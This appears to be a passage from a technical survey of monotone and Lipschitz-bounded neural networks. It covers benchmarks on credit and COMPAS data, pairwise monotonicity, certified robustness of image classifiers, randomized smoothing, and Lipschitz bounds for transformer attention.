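Restricting $B$ to monotone functions excludes no safe system in principle, provided that raising any coordinate of an unsafe state leaves it unsafe. Under that condition, the paper proves that a monotone system is safe exactly when it has a monotone barrier certificate. However, the certificate in the proof jumps between two values, so the paper's approximation theorem for its networks, which covers only continuous functions, doesn't apply to it. Training can also fail for other reasons. The program then returns "FAIL", which doesn't show that the system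 is unsafe.

On a population model with two species, the new method took 5.2 seconds and nine simulator queries. A counterexample-guided tool took 47.5 seconds, and a method based on Lipschitz bounds took 85.9 seconds and a million queries. With three species, neither of the other two methods finished within 12 hours, while the new method took 10.1 seconds for 100 species. It certified a power network with 13,659 states in about 13 minutes and a 1,000-state traffic model in about nine. The comparison favours the new method because it can assume that the system is monotone, and the other two methods do not use this property.

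The user supplies that assumption, and the program does not check it. If raising one state can lower another at the next step, the highest corner may no longer be the worst case, so a loss of zero is not a proof.

A monotone architecture alone was also not enough to produce a certificate. In tests on the traffic model and a population model with 2,000 species, neither a plain network with non-negative weights nor a classical min-max network of similar size produced one within 12 hours. The number of boxes can be large even in low dimensions. A traffic example with two states needed 103,000 boxes for a certificate with a one-step horizon. A longer horizon can reduce the number, and the certificate for the 1,000-state traffic model used a horizon of 50,000 steps.

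The table compares pure construction with verification of an unrestricted network.

| | Construction | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of properties | Properties that the architecture can enforce, such as monotonicity, convexity or a Lipschitz bound | Any input-output property that the verifier's language can express |
| Region covered | Usually all inputs | The region that the verifier checked |
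| Effect on training | Excludes some functions, sometimes including ones that have the property | None, unless the network has to be easy to verify |
| Cost | Possibly lower accuracy, a larger network or slower training | A verifier run for each property, with exponential time in the worst case |
| Possible answers | The property always holds | Proved, refuted with a counterexample, or unknown |
| After retraining | The property still holds | The proof no longer applies, and the verifier has to run again |

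## Experiments on tabular data: what monotonicity costs in accuracy

To measure how much monotonicity reduces accuracy, a researcher can train the same model on the same data with and without the constraint. Most published experiments instead compare monotone methods with one another.

### The usual benchmarks

Five data sets recur in papers on monotone networks.

| Data set | What the model predicts | Inputs | Monotone inputs |
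|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Whether a person reoffends within two years | 13 | 4 |
| Blog Feedback | Number of comments on a blog post within 24 hours | 280 | 8 |
| Loan Defaulter | Whether a borrower defaults | 28 | 5 |
| AutoMPG | A car's fuel economy in miles per gallon | 7 | 3 |
| Heart Disease | Whether a patient has heart disease | 13 | 2 |

The AutoMPG data set has 398 cars, while Loan Defaulter has about half a million loans. COMPAS has 6,172 people, and its monotone inputs are counts of earlier offences. *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society* (2023) uses a version with 7,214 people, of whom 45% reoffended, so always predicting "no new offence" would be right about 55% of the time.

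Sartor and colleagues compared their activation switch with eight other methods. These include XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and a 2024 design by Kim and Lee, which also constrains the signs of the weights. Lower numbers are better for Blog Feedback and AutoMPG.

| Method | COMPAS, accuracy (%) | Blog Feedback, root mean squared error | Loan Defaulter, accuracy (%) | AutoMPG, mean squared error | Heart Disease, accuracy (%) |
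|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost with monotone trees | 68.5 ± 0.1 | 0.176 ± 0.005 | 63.7 ± 0.1 | – | – |
| Penalty, then certification by a solver | 68.8 ± 0.2 | 0.159 ± 0.001 | 65.2 ± 0.1 | – | – |
| Non-negative weights with sigmoids | 69.3 ± 0.1 | 0.154 ± 0.001 | 65.2 ± 0.1 | 10.31 ± 1.86 | 89 ± 1 |
| Deep lattice network | 67.9 ± 0.3 | 0.161 ± 0.001 | 65.1 ± 0.2 | 13.34 ± 2.42 | 86 ± 2 |
| Min-max network | 67.8 ± 0.1 | 0.163 ± 0.001 | 64.9 ± 0.1 | 10.14 ± 1.54 | 75 ± 4 |
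| Non-negative weights with mixed activations | 69.2 ± 0.2 | 0.154 ± 0.001 | 65.3 ± 0.1 | 8.37 ± 0.08 | 89 ± 0 |
| Kim and Lee's network | 69.3 ± 0.9 | 0.150 ± 0.001 | 65.0 ± 0.1 | 7.44 ± 1.20 | 88 ± 4 |
| Bounded network plus linear term | 69.3 ± 0.1 | 0.160 ± 0.001 | 65.4 ± 0.1 | 7.58 ± 1.20 | 90 ± 2 |
| Activation switch | 69.5 ± 0.1 | 0.149 ± 0.001 | 65.4 ± 0.1 | 7.34 ± 0.46 | 94 ± 1 |

These figures come from more than one experiment, and Sartor and colleagues don't say which methods they reran. The row for the bounded network matches, up to rounding, the results that Nolte and colleagues published for their own method. Nolte and colleagues took the figures for competing methods from two 2020 papers, one by Liu and co-authors and the other by Sivaraman and co-authors. On the first three data sets, the figures for XGBoost, deep lattice networks and min-max networks are identical to figures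 published by 2020.

The row for sigmoid networks appears to be new. In a 2020 result, a network with non-negative weights reached 67.3% accuracy on COMPAS, two points below the figure in that row. That gap is wider than the 1.7 points between the table's best and worst methods on the same dataset. The two networks may have used different activations, and such details can evidently affect accuracy as much as the choice of construction.

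Many of the differences between methods are also close to the reported spread. On AutoMPG, the best three methods differ by 0.24, with spreads of 0.46 to 1.20. On Loan Defaulter, the eight methods other than XGBoost lie between 64.9% and 65.4%. Some differences are larger. On Heart Disease, for example, the min-max network scores 75%, at least 11 points below every other method.

The spreads measure variation across repeated training runs and leave out the variation due to which people happened to be in the test set. With a test set of about 1,235 people, which is usual for COMPAS, an accuracy of 69% has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Comparisons between methods tested on the same people are more precise because the methods share much of this error, but a lead of 0.2 points is still weak evidence of which method would do best on other people.

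The benchmarks also require little flexibility. Nolte and colleagues reached 69.3% on COMPAS with a network of 37 parameters, while the solver-certified network reached 68.8% with 23,112. On Blog Feedback, they reduced the error from 0.160 to 0.155 by using fewer inputs, which also shrank the network from 2,225 parameters to 177. Since 272 of the 280 inputs in Blog Feedback are free, results there may depend more on how a design handles free inputs than on how it enforces monotonicity. Blog Feedback is also the only data set for which Sartor and colleagues tuned their network's settings.

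All nine rows describe monotone models. The table can help a bank choose among them, but it does not show how accurate an unconstrained network of the same architecture would be.

### The cost of an unsuitable monotone architecture

Seungil You and colleagues also compared only monotone models in their experiments with deep lattice networks, so their results don't test their claim that monotonicity improves generalization. In one experiment, they trained on 241,325 examples from the United States and tested on examples from 20 other countries. The best deep lattice network had an accuracy of 74.4% on held-out American data and 72.5% abroad. Without results from an unconstrained model, we can't tell whether monotonicity made this drop smaller.

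Their results suggest that an unsuitable monotone architecture can reduce accuracy. On two data sets where all inputs were monotone, they tested a ReLU network with non-negative weights, which can represent only convex functions. On the first, which involved predicting human raters' scores, its mean squared error was 1.394, compared with 1.210 for a deep lattice network. Size does not explain the gap, because an ensemble of small lattices reached 1.211 with fewer parameters than the ReLU network. On the second, the ReLU network's accuracy was 62.9%, compared with 65.3% for the deep lattice network.

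The unintended convexity is a plausible cause, but probably not the only one. A min-max network isn't limited to convex functions, yet it did only slightly better than the ReLU network, with an error of 1.345 and an accuracy of 63.7%, though this may be due to how the min-max network was trained.

### The same model with and without the constraint

Chen and Ye (2022), in *Monotonic Neural Additive Models*, made the direct comparison for credit scoring. A neural additive model has a separate small network for each input and adds up their outputs:

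$$f(x)=\beta+f_1(x_1)+\dots+f_d(x_d).$$

The model is monotone in an input exactly when that input's own network is, so each check involves a curve in one variable. Chen and Ye penalized negative slopes at evenly spaced points and raised the penalty until the violations disappeared. Because they used a soft constraint and checked it thoroughly, their experiments measure how much accuracy is lost to monotonicity itself rather than to a particular construction.

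The first data set covers 30,000 credit-card holders in Taiwan, 22% of whom defaulted. The measure of accuracy is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a random defaulter a higher risk than a random non-defaulter. The AUC was 79.2% for the monotone additive model, 78.9% for both the unconstrained additive model and an ordinary network, and 73.6% for logistic regression. On a second data set, Give Me Some Credit, with about 121,000 borrowers, all three neural models reached 80.0%.

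Monotonicity therefore caused no measurable loss of accuracy on either data set. The 0.3-point gain on the Taiwan data could be chance, since Chen and Ye report results from a single split, with no measure of spread. Their networks also had only one hidden layer of two units, so the constraint had little flexibility to remove.

Results for decision trees are similar. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) compares constrained and unconstrained boosted trees on five credit data sets, using three software libraries. The constraints reduced accuracy only slightly when the data sets were large and the inputs well understood. Constraints with the wrong sign, such as requiring default risk to rise with income, reduced AUC by 2.5% to 21.2%. These figures may not apply to neural networks.

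Monotonic networks lost some accuracy in two smaller experiments. Sartor and colleagues fitted the function $x+\cos x$, which never decreases because its slope, $1-\sin x$, is never negative. With 256 units per layer, the network with the activation switch had a slightly higher training loss than an ordinary network. The function is monotone, so the gap must come from the network's size or its training.

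Nolte and colleagues describe a simplified version of their particle-physics task with two inputs, in which the monotone models missed a few percent more of the target decays than an ordinary network did. But the monotone models detected long-lived particles almost equally well at every lifetime, whereas the ordinary network rejected decays far from the collision point. The physicists preferred the monotone models because unusual events are the most likely to reveal new physics.

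### When one input must count for more than another

A credit score can be monotone in every input and still reward a borrower for paying later. Suppose $a$ is the number of payments that were 30–59 days late, $b$ is the number that were 60–89 days late, and $f$ is the predicted risk of default. Monotonicity ensures that $f$ never falls when $a$ or $b$ rises, but it doesn't compare the two. *Pairwise monotonicity* adds the requirement that the longer delay count for at least as much:

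$$f(a+c,\,b)\le f(a,\,b+c)\quad\text{for every } c>0.$$

Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, distinguish a weak version, which requires the inequality only when $a=b$, from a strong version, which requires it for all $a$ and $b$. The weak version suits inputs such as recent and older late payments, because a fifth recent late payment may matter less than a first older one. They argue for the strong version when the inputs are delays of different lengths.

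Their example from Give Me Some Credit shows what can go wrong with the weak version. An additive model that satisfied it made the following contributions to the predicted risk:

| Length of delay | No late payments | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–59 days | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 60–89 days | 0 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 90 days or more | 0 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

A borrower has one late payment in each of the two longer categories and then misses another payment. If she pays it after 30–59 days, her total is $0.8+1.4+1.7=3.9$. If she waits another month, it moves to the second category and her total falls to $0+1.7+1.7=3.4$, so she would be better off under this model if she waited.

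An additive model can avoid this only if every increase in the second row is at least as large as every increase in the first. Here the second 60–89-day delay adds 0.3, while the first 30–59-day delay adds 0.8. If the curve for longer delays levels off completely, the curve for shorter delays has to be flat everywhere. Chen and Ye therefore replaced the three separate curves with one joint function. It gives the borrower 3.1 if she pays earlier and 3.2 if she waits. In many other cases the two values are equal to one decimal place, so waiting no longer helps the borrower but may not hurt her.

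The table shows the AUC of each model, in percent.

| Data set | Ordinary network | Additive, unconstrained | Monotone, weak pairwise | Monotone, strong pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 79.5 | 79.8 | 80.0 | 80.2 |
| COMPAS | 71.9 | 71.8 | 71.7 | 71.9 |
| Heart failure | 87.0 | 89.8 | 90.6 | 90.6 |

On COMPAS, a felony had to count for at least as much as a misdemeanour. The model with strong pairwise monotonicity tied for the highest AUC but also misclassified the largest share of cases, 34.3%, which suggests that the differences are mostly noise. On the first two data sets, the models in the last two columns differ in more than the constraint, because the joint function can represent interactions that the additive model cannot. For heart failure, the relevant inputs can only be 0 or 1, so weak and strong pairwise monotonicity are the same.

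These constraints are also imposed through penalties at a grid of points, and Chen and Ye write that no method is yet available for certifying all three types of monotonicity. As printed, their training procedure stops as soon as any one of its three penalties reaches zero, but they presumably meant all three.

### Can a true constraint help when data are scarce?

In a simple case, a true constraint can only help. Suppose 10% of borrowers with no late payments default, and 12% of those with one late payment do. A bank takes small samples of equal size from both groups and observes default rates of 14% and 9%. If the fitted rate must not be lower for borrowers with a late payment, the closest fit to the observed rates is 11.5% for both groups. The sum of squared errors relative to the true rates drops from $4^2+3^2=25$ to $1.5^2+0.5^2=2.5$.

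This correction is the same kind of projection that lattice networks use, and it never increases the squared error if the true rates satisfy the constraint. With more data, the observed rates are usually in the right order already, so they need less correction. If the constraint is false, the error it introduces remains however much data the bank collects. Gradient descent on a network does not compute an exact projection, so this argument doesn't guarantee that a monotone network will generalize better.

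The heart-failure data, with only 299 patients, provide the closest test of the idea. The unconstrained additive model associated high blood pressure and diabetes with better survival, and the constraint removed these associations. The share of wrong classifications fell from 18.9% to 17.6%, or from 14 to 13 of the 74 test patients.

*Functional Gradient Flows for Constrained Sampling* (2024) reports another favourable result on COMPAS, for Bayesian neural networks, which average over many plausible settings of the weights. The constrained versions were more accurate than the unconstrained one and violated monotonicity less. But the versions also used different sampling algorithms, so the constraint may not fully explain the difference.

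Nolte and colleagues fitted an ordinary network and their monotone network to noisy data from a monotone function of one input, leaving gaps in the training data. The ordinary network followed the noise and behaved erratically beyond the data, while theirs never decreased. Their network also had a Lipschitz bound, which smooths a function whether or not it is monotone, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of monotonicity.

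*What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, by contrast, finds that constraints can restrict a model too much when many inputs are constrained and data are limited. None of these experiments compared constrained and unconstrained models trained on samples of different sizes from the same data set, which would be the most direct test.

Average accuracy may also fail to show the benefit of monotonicity, because a large data set can still be sparse in places. In the Taiwanese data, the observed default rate rises with the length of the latest payment delay up to three months, then falls at four. Chen and Ye suspect that debt collectors and the selection of customers caused this drop, although they can't confirm it from the data. The unconstrained model's predicted risk fell for delays of more than two months, while the monotone model's stayed almost level.

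The latest delay was longer than four months for only 65 of the 30,000 customers, so correcting every prediction for them would change overall accuracy by about 0.2 points at most. The test set is a random quarter of the same data, so it contains the same misleading pattern. A model that correctly gave these customers a higher risk might score slightly worse on the test set.

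## Experiments on image classification: certified robustness against accuracy

Requiring monotonicity barely reduced accuracy on credit data, but a Lipschitz bound greatly reduces the accuracy of image classifiers. On ImageNet, the largest version of LipNeXt classifies 57.0% of photographs correctly. ResNet-50, an ordinary network with about one-eightieth of the parameters, reaches 76% to 81%, depending on the training recipe.

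### What the benchmarks measure

Researchers use four datasets of photographs. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain images of 32 by 32 pixels. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels, while ImageNet has 1,000 classes and larger images, usually reduced to 224 by 224 pixels. The certified robust accuracy at 36/255 is the share of test images with a correct prediction and a certified radius of at least 36/255. It is a lower bound on accuracy under the strongest possible attack of that size.

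Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. An attacker who has to produce such a file and stay within 36/255 can change at most $36^2=1{,}296$ of a CIFAR image's 3,072 values, by one step each. Brightening the whole image by one step is a change of length $\sqrt{3072}/255\approx0.217$, which is outside that radius. On ImageNet, some papers also report a radius of 1, following the custom in work on randomized smoothing. An ImageNet photograph has 150,528 values, so brightening it by one step is a change of length 1.52, which also exceeds the radius, so these certificates protect against finely tuned changes but not ordinary changes in lighting.

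### Progress since 2021

The table shows, in percent, some of the results that Hu and colleagues list for CIFAR-10 without added training images. LiResNet is a residual network whose training penalizes the estimated norms of its layers, and BRONet is the network that Lai and colleagues built from block reflectors.

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
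|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley layers (2021) | 21 million | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| Almost-orthogonal layers (2022) | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| LiResNet (2024) | 83 million | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt, small (2026) | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt, large (2026) | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |

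In five years, certified accuracy at 36/255 rose by almost 12 points and clean accuracy by about 10. At 108/255, the 2022 network still has the highest certified accuracy, although its clean accuracy is the lowest in the table. The ranking depends on the radius because designers can use the training loss to trade clean accuracy against certified accuracy. Brau and colleagues note that a higher temperature in the loss improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy.

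Certified accuracy is lower on harder datasets, but it has risen there too. On CIFAR-100, it went from 29.2% with Cayley layers to 44.1% with the large LipNeXt. Some other published figures may be too high. Boissin and colleagues found that the HouseHolder activation, as originally coded, had a Lipschitz constant of $\sqrt2$ instead of 1.

Better layers explain only part of the progress. Lai and colleagues put seven kinds of layer into the same network design and trained each version with the same loss and the same generated images. Certified accuracy at 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.4% to 49.1% on CIFAR-100. The versions differed in depth because of memory limits. The network had 12 backbone layers of the kinds that use less memory, but only six Cayley layers or two LOT layers. LOT's last place on CIFAR-10 may therefore be due to its memory use.

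In 2024, Prach and co-authors made a more systematic comparison of memory, speed and certified accuracy under equal compute. According to Brau and colleagues, this comparison showed that residual connections, as in the convex potential layer, improve performance. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* cites it as evidence that certified robustness depends on model size and training time.

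On ImageNet, Lai and colleagues added their improvements to LiResNet one at a time. The logit annealing loss gave more than half of the total gain, raising certified accuracy at 36/255 from 35.3% to 36.6%. A different pooling step then raised it to 37.1%, and block reflectors raised it to 37.6%.

The LipNeXt network with two billion parameters reaches a certified accuracy of 41.2% at a radius of 36/255. Hu and colleagues trained a second network of the same size for a radius of 1, which has a clean accuracy of 41.0% and a certified accuracy of 22.4%. Training for a radius seven times as large lowered clean accuracy by 16 points.

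Hu and colleagues report a lead over earlier work of 3 points at radius 36/255 and 8 points at radius 1. But their comparison at 36/255 includes a BRONet with 86 million parameters that reached 40.7% after training on additional generated images, half a point behind LipNeXt. At radius 1, the only competitor is a LiResNet with 51 million parameters, so the 8-point lead reflects both a new design and a network 40 times as large. Training speed is the clearer advance. On the same hardware, a LipNeXt with a billion parameters takes 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet, compared with 10.5 for the much smaller BRONet.

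### Ordinary and adversarially trained networks

Ordinary classifiers trained on enough data have been far more accurate than Lipschitz-bounded ones for years. In 2020, a vision transformer pre-trained on about 300 million additional images reached 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 88.6% on ImageNet. ResNet-50 is a fairer comparison for LipNeXt on ImageNet, because neither was trained on additional images. But clean accuracy doesn't measure how a network performs under attack.

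*Adversarial training* makes a network more robust without giving a guarantee. At each training step, an attack program searches for the small change to each image that most increases the loss, and the network trains on the altered images. After training, researchers can only count how many test images the network still classifies correctly under known attacks. Brau and colleagues report that the best result on CIFAR-10 is 74%, achieved by a 2024 model that Bartoldson and co-authors trained on 300 million generated images.

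That test lets every colour value change by up to 8 steps, which can add up to a Euclidean length of 1.74, about twelve times 36/255, so the 74% is not comparable with LipNeXt's certified accuracy. Lai and colleagues attacked a BRONet under the same rule, and its accuracy fell to 21.0%, as expected for a network trained for much smaller changes. They also list SABR, a method designed for this kind of change that bounds every neuron's output during training. Its certified accuracy is 35.3% and its clean accuracy is 52.0%. SortNet, a 1-Lipschitz network from 2022, reached a certified accuracy of about 40% for changes of this size, far below the 74% that withstood known attacks.

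### Randomized smoothing

*Randomized smoothing* produces a certificate for any existing classifier. The program adds random Gaussian noise to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the class with the most votes. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A(x)$ the probability that a noisy copy of image $x$ gets class $A$, and $\Phi$ the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Salman and co-authors proved in 2019 that

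$$x\mapsto\Phi^{-1}(p_A(x))$$

has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/\sigma$, whatever the original classifier.

The noisy copies form a cloud around $x$, and a share $p$ of the cloud lies in the region that the classifier assigns to $A$. An attacker who moves $x$ by a distance $r$ moves the cloud with it. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, of all regions that hold a share $p$ of the cloud, a half-space can lose the most, and it does so when the cloud moves straight towards its flat edge. That edge is a distance of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$ before the move and $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)-r$ after it, so $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ falls by exactly $r/\sigma$ in this worst case and by no more than that in any other.

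The transformed score of another class $B$ can rise by at most $r/\sigma$, so the gap between the two shrinks by at most $2r/\sigma$. If $B$ is the runner-up, the prediction cannot change within the radius

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

This radius is again the certificate of a Lipschitz-bounded classifier, the score gap divided by the fastest rate at which the gap can close. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the radius is 0.64. More noise lowers the Lipschitz constant but makes the images harder to recognize.

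The program has to estimate $p_A$ from a sample. Suppose all of 1,000 noisy copies get class $A$. If the designer accepts a 0.1% risk of a false certificate, the program can conclude only that $p_A\ge0.9931$, which gives a radius of 1.23 at $\sigma=0.5$. With 100,000 copies, all in class $A$, the radius is 1.91. A Lipschitz-bounded network needs one pass per image, but Hu and colleagues report that smoothing needs thousands to tens of thousands, so most papers test at most 1,000 images.

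Hu and colleagues also argue that even a 0.1% risk makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that lowering it would take many more samples. But when the votes are unanimous, the same number of samples can give a much lower risk with only a slightly smaller radius. With 100,000 samples, cutting the risk from 0.1% to 0.0001% reduces the radius from 1.91 to 1.82.

Smoothing has a large lead on ImageNet. In 2022, Carlini and co-authors reported a certified accuracy of 71% at a radius of 0.5. Their certificates also cover the smaller radius of 36/255, where LipNeXt has 41.2%. The comparison favours smoothing, because Carlini and co-authors used a classifier pre-trained on additional images and a separate diffusion model to remove the noise before classification. In October 2026, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*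 still named both smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the best certified methods against Euclidean perturbations.

The figures in the next table differ in the changes they allow and in the evidence behind them.

| Method | Data set | Allowed change | Robust accuracy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, 512 million parameters, with generated images | CIFAR-10 | Euclidean length of 36/255 | 81.7% | Proof |
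| SABR | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 in every value | 35.3% | Proof |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 in every value | 74% | Known attacks fail |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | ImageNet | Euclidean length of 36/255 | 41.2% | Proof |
| Randomized smoothing | ImageNet | Euclidean length of 0.5 | 71% | Proof from sampled votes, with a small risk of error |

### Larger networks and more images

*An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme* (2025) states that 1-Lipschitz networks lack the usual scaling laws. But Hu and colleagues found steady gains from width when they trained LipNeXt on 400 of ImageNet's classes for a radius of 1. Quadrupling the width of a 32-layer network raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0% and clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7%, with about 16 times as many parameters.

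Depth helped less. At a fixed width of 2,048, certified accuracy rose from 24.7% with 16 layers to 26.9% with 64, and doubling the depth to 128 made no difference. Among networks with a billion parameters, 32 layers worked best, but depths from 8 to 128 layers all came within 1.4 points of each other.

On CIFAR-10, the larger LipNeXt in the first table has higher certified accuracy at 36/255 but is 2.6 points worse at 108/255. Hu and colleagues report that, as the network grows further, clean accuracy keeps improving while certified accuracy falls, which is known as *robust overfitting*. The network has large score gaps on its training images, but they don't carry over to new ones.

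Images from a diffusion model reduce the problem. The table shows LipNeXt's results on CIFAR-10, in percent.

| Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 million | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| 256 million | Yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| 512 million | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

For the network with 256 million parameters, generated images raised certified accuracy by 6.0 points at 36/255 and 11.6 points at 108/255. Doubling the network's size with these images also improved every figure. The larger LipNeXt comes close to the clean accuracy of ordinary networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone, which is typically about 95%, though it uses added data.

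According to Brau and colleagues, Prach and Lampert found that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% certified accuracy. More data may not keep helping at this rate. Lai and colleagues describe a public collection of 4 million generated images, 80 times the 50,000 real ones, or more than six doublings. If each doubling added 5 points, the total gain would exceed 30 points, but LipNeXt gained only 6 to 12. Either generated images help less than real ones, or each doubling adds less than the one before.

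### Explanations for the remaining gap

One possible cause is that the certificates underestimate the networks' robustness. Lai and colleagues tested this by running AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, on a smaller BRONet with a clean accuracy of 81.1% on CIFAR-10.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 69.9% | 76.1% |
| 72/255 | 55.3% | 69.7% |
| 108/255 | 40.4% | 62.6% |

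The true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack. A perfect verifier could raise the certified figure by at most 6.2 points at 36/255 and 22.2 points at 108/255. Some of that gap may be images that a stronger attack would make the network misclassify. Loose certificates cannot explain why the network misclassifies almost one image in five without any attack, because tighter certificates for the trained network would not change its clean accuracy.

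A shortage of data is a better explanation on CIFAR-10, where larger networks overfit and generated images help. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) construct a setting in which an accurate classifier is easy to learn and a robust one exists, but learning the robust one takes an exponential amount of data. They also find that image data contain low-magnitude directions that help ordinary classifiers but not robust ones. Suppose a faint texture separates cats from dogs by a distance of 0.1. An ordinary network can rely on this texture, but an attacker can erase it with a change of 0.05. A network that has to be stable within 0.14 must therefore use larger features, such as head shape, which may vary more and take more examples to learn.

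Lai and colleagues instead emphasize limited capacity. They observed that no score gap exceeded 2.0 on the training images, even when the loss rewarded larger gaps more strongly. They also derive a lower bound on the training loss:

$$\text{training loss}\;\ge\;P_e-2\mathfrak R-3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here the loss counts images with too small a gap, $P_e$ is the network's error rate on new images, and $n$ is the number of training images. $\mathfrak R$ measures how flexible this kind of network is, and a small Lipschitz constant keeps it low. The inequality is a rearranged standard generalization bound and holds with probability $1-\delta$. It shows that an inflexible network's training loss can't be much lower than its error rate on new images. It doesn't show that this error rate has to be high, so the theorem alone doesn't explain the gap.

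The scaling experiments are better evidence for limited capacity, at least on ImageNet. Widening the networks improved certified accuracy without added images, which suggests that the smaller ones were underfitting. But BRONet also gained about 3 points from 2 million generated images, so data matters too.

A real conflict between accuracy and stability would be harder to overcome. LipNeXt lost 16 points of clean accuracy when it was trained for radius 1, which could be a sign of such a conflict, but a network with too little capacity would show the same trade-off. Prach and Lampert argue against a real conflict on the grounds that people are usually both accurate and robust on such tasks. On CIFAR-10, generated images improved both clean and certified accuracy, which also suggests that the networks had not reached a hard limit.

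For larger changes, robust accuracy may have a limit. Brau and colleagues cite a scaling law for adversarial training on CIFAR-10 that levels off at about 90% robust accuracy. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, roughly a billion times the compute used for the 74% model, though these estimates rely on a long extrapolation.

At 36/255 on ImageNet, the smoothing result is strong evidence that a certified accuracy much higher than 41.2% is possible. Carlini and co-authors' classifier keeps its correct prediction within a distance of 0.5 for about 71% of the images tested, apart from a small statistical risk. As with two classes, distances to the decision boundary give a 1-Lipschitz score function that makes the same decisions, where each class's score is the image's distance from the edge of that class's region, or 0 outside it. For these images, the winning score is at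 least 0.5 and all the others are 0, so the usual formula certifies a radius of at least $0.5/\sqrt2\approx0.35$, well above $36/255\approx0.14$. A suitable 1-Lipschitz function therefore exists, but nobody has yet trained a Lipschitz-bounded network that comes close to it.

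## Experiments on transformers: bounding the Lipschitz constant of attention

Hu and colleagues left attention, the central operation of the transformers behind today's language models, out of LipNeXt because it "lacks straightforward Lipschitz control".

### Why attention has no finite Lipschitz constant

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector, its embedding. An attention layer then replaces each token's vector with a weighted average over all tokens. In its simplest form, the output for token $i$ is

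$$f_i(x)=\sum_j P_{ij}\,x_j,\qquad P_{ij}=\frac{e^{x_i\cdot x_j}}{\sum_k e^{x_i\cdot x_k}}.$$

In practice, trained matrices turn each vector into a query, a key and a value. The score in the exponent is the dot product of a query and a key, and the layer averages the values. The layer also divides each score by $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of entries in a query.

A linear layer uses the same weights for every input, so there is a fixed limit on how much it can amplify a change in the input. Attention computes its weights from the input, so a small change in the input can also change the weights. For example, with three one-number tokens $t$, 10 and $-10$, all of the first token's scores are zero at $t=0$, so the weights are equal and its output is 0. Increasing $t$ to 0.1 changes the scores to 0.01, 1 and $-1$ and the weights to 0.25, 0.66 and 0.09, which raises the output to 5.76.

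If the other two tokens are at $R$ and $-R$, the slope at $t=0$ is $(1+2R^2)/3$. That is 67 for $R=10$ and 6,667 for $R=100$, so no finite Lipschitz constant holds for every $R$. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves this for attention in general, unless the trained matrices are zero.

### What bounded inputs change

If no token's vector is longer than $R$, attention does have a finite constant. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, prove that for $n$ tokens it is at most

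$$\sqrt3\,\|V\|\,\sqrt{\|A\|^2R^4(4n+1)+n},$$

where $V$ is the value matrix and $A$ combines the query and key matrices. With both norms equal to 1 and $R=1$, the bound is 39 for 100 tokens and 387 for 10,000. With $R=10$ it is already about 3,470 for 100 tokens.

Attention can actually reach the $\sqrt n$ growth rate in the bound. If all $n$ tokens put their whole weight on one token, moving that token by $\delta$ moves every output by $\delta$, so the combined output moves a Euclidean distance of $\sqrt n\,\delta$. Castin and colleagues constructed inputs with this growth rate for attention layers from the transformers BERT and GPT-2. On ordinary text of up to 100 tokens, the steepest local slope grew more slowly, roughly as $n^{1/4}$, in BERT and in a GPT-2 with random weights. In the trained GPT-2 it could grow faster than $\sqrt n$, apparently because text length was correlated with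 the size of the token vectors.

Another bound holds for texts of any length, but it contains the factor $e^{2\|A\|R^2}$. With the values that Castin and colleagues measured in trained BERT and GPT-2 models, this factor is roughly $10^{86}$ or more. Dividing the layer's output by such a number would make the layer 1-Lipschitz but reduce its output to practically zero.

Transformers usually keep their token vectors bounded with layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. When the standard deviation is small, the division magnifies differences between vectors. For example, it turns $(0.001,-0.001)$ into $(1,-1)$ and $(-0.001,0.001)$ into $(-1,1)$, making the difference between them a thousand times larger. Adding a small constant to the variance bounds this magnification, but with a constant of $10^{-5}$ it can still reach a factor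 of 316.

### Scores based on distance

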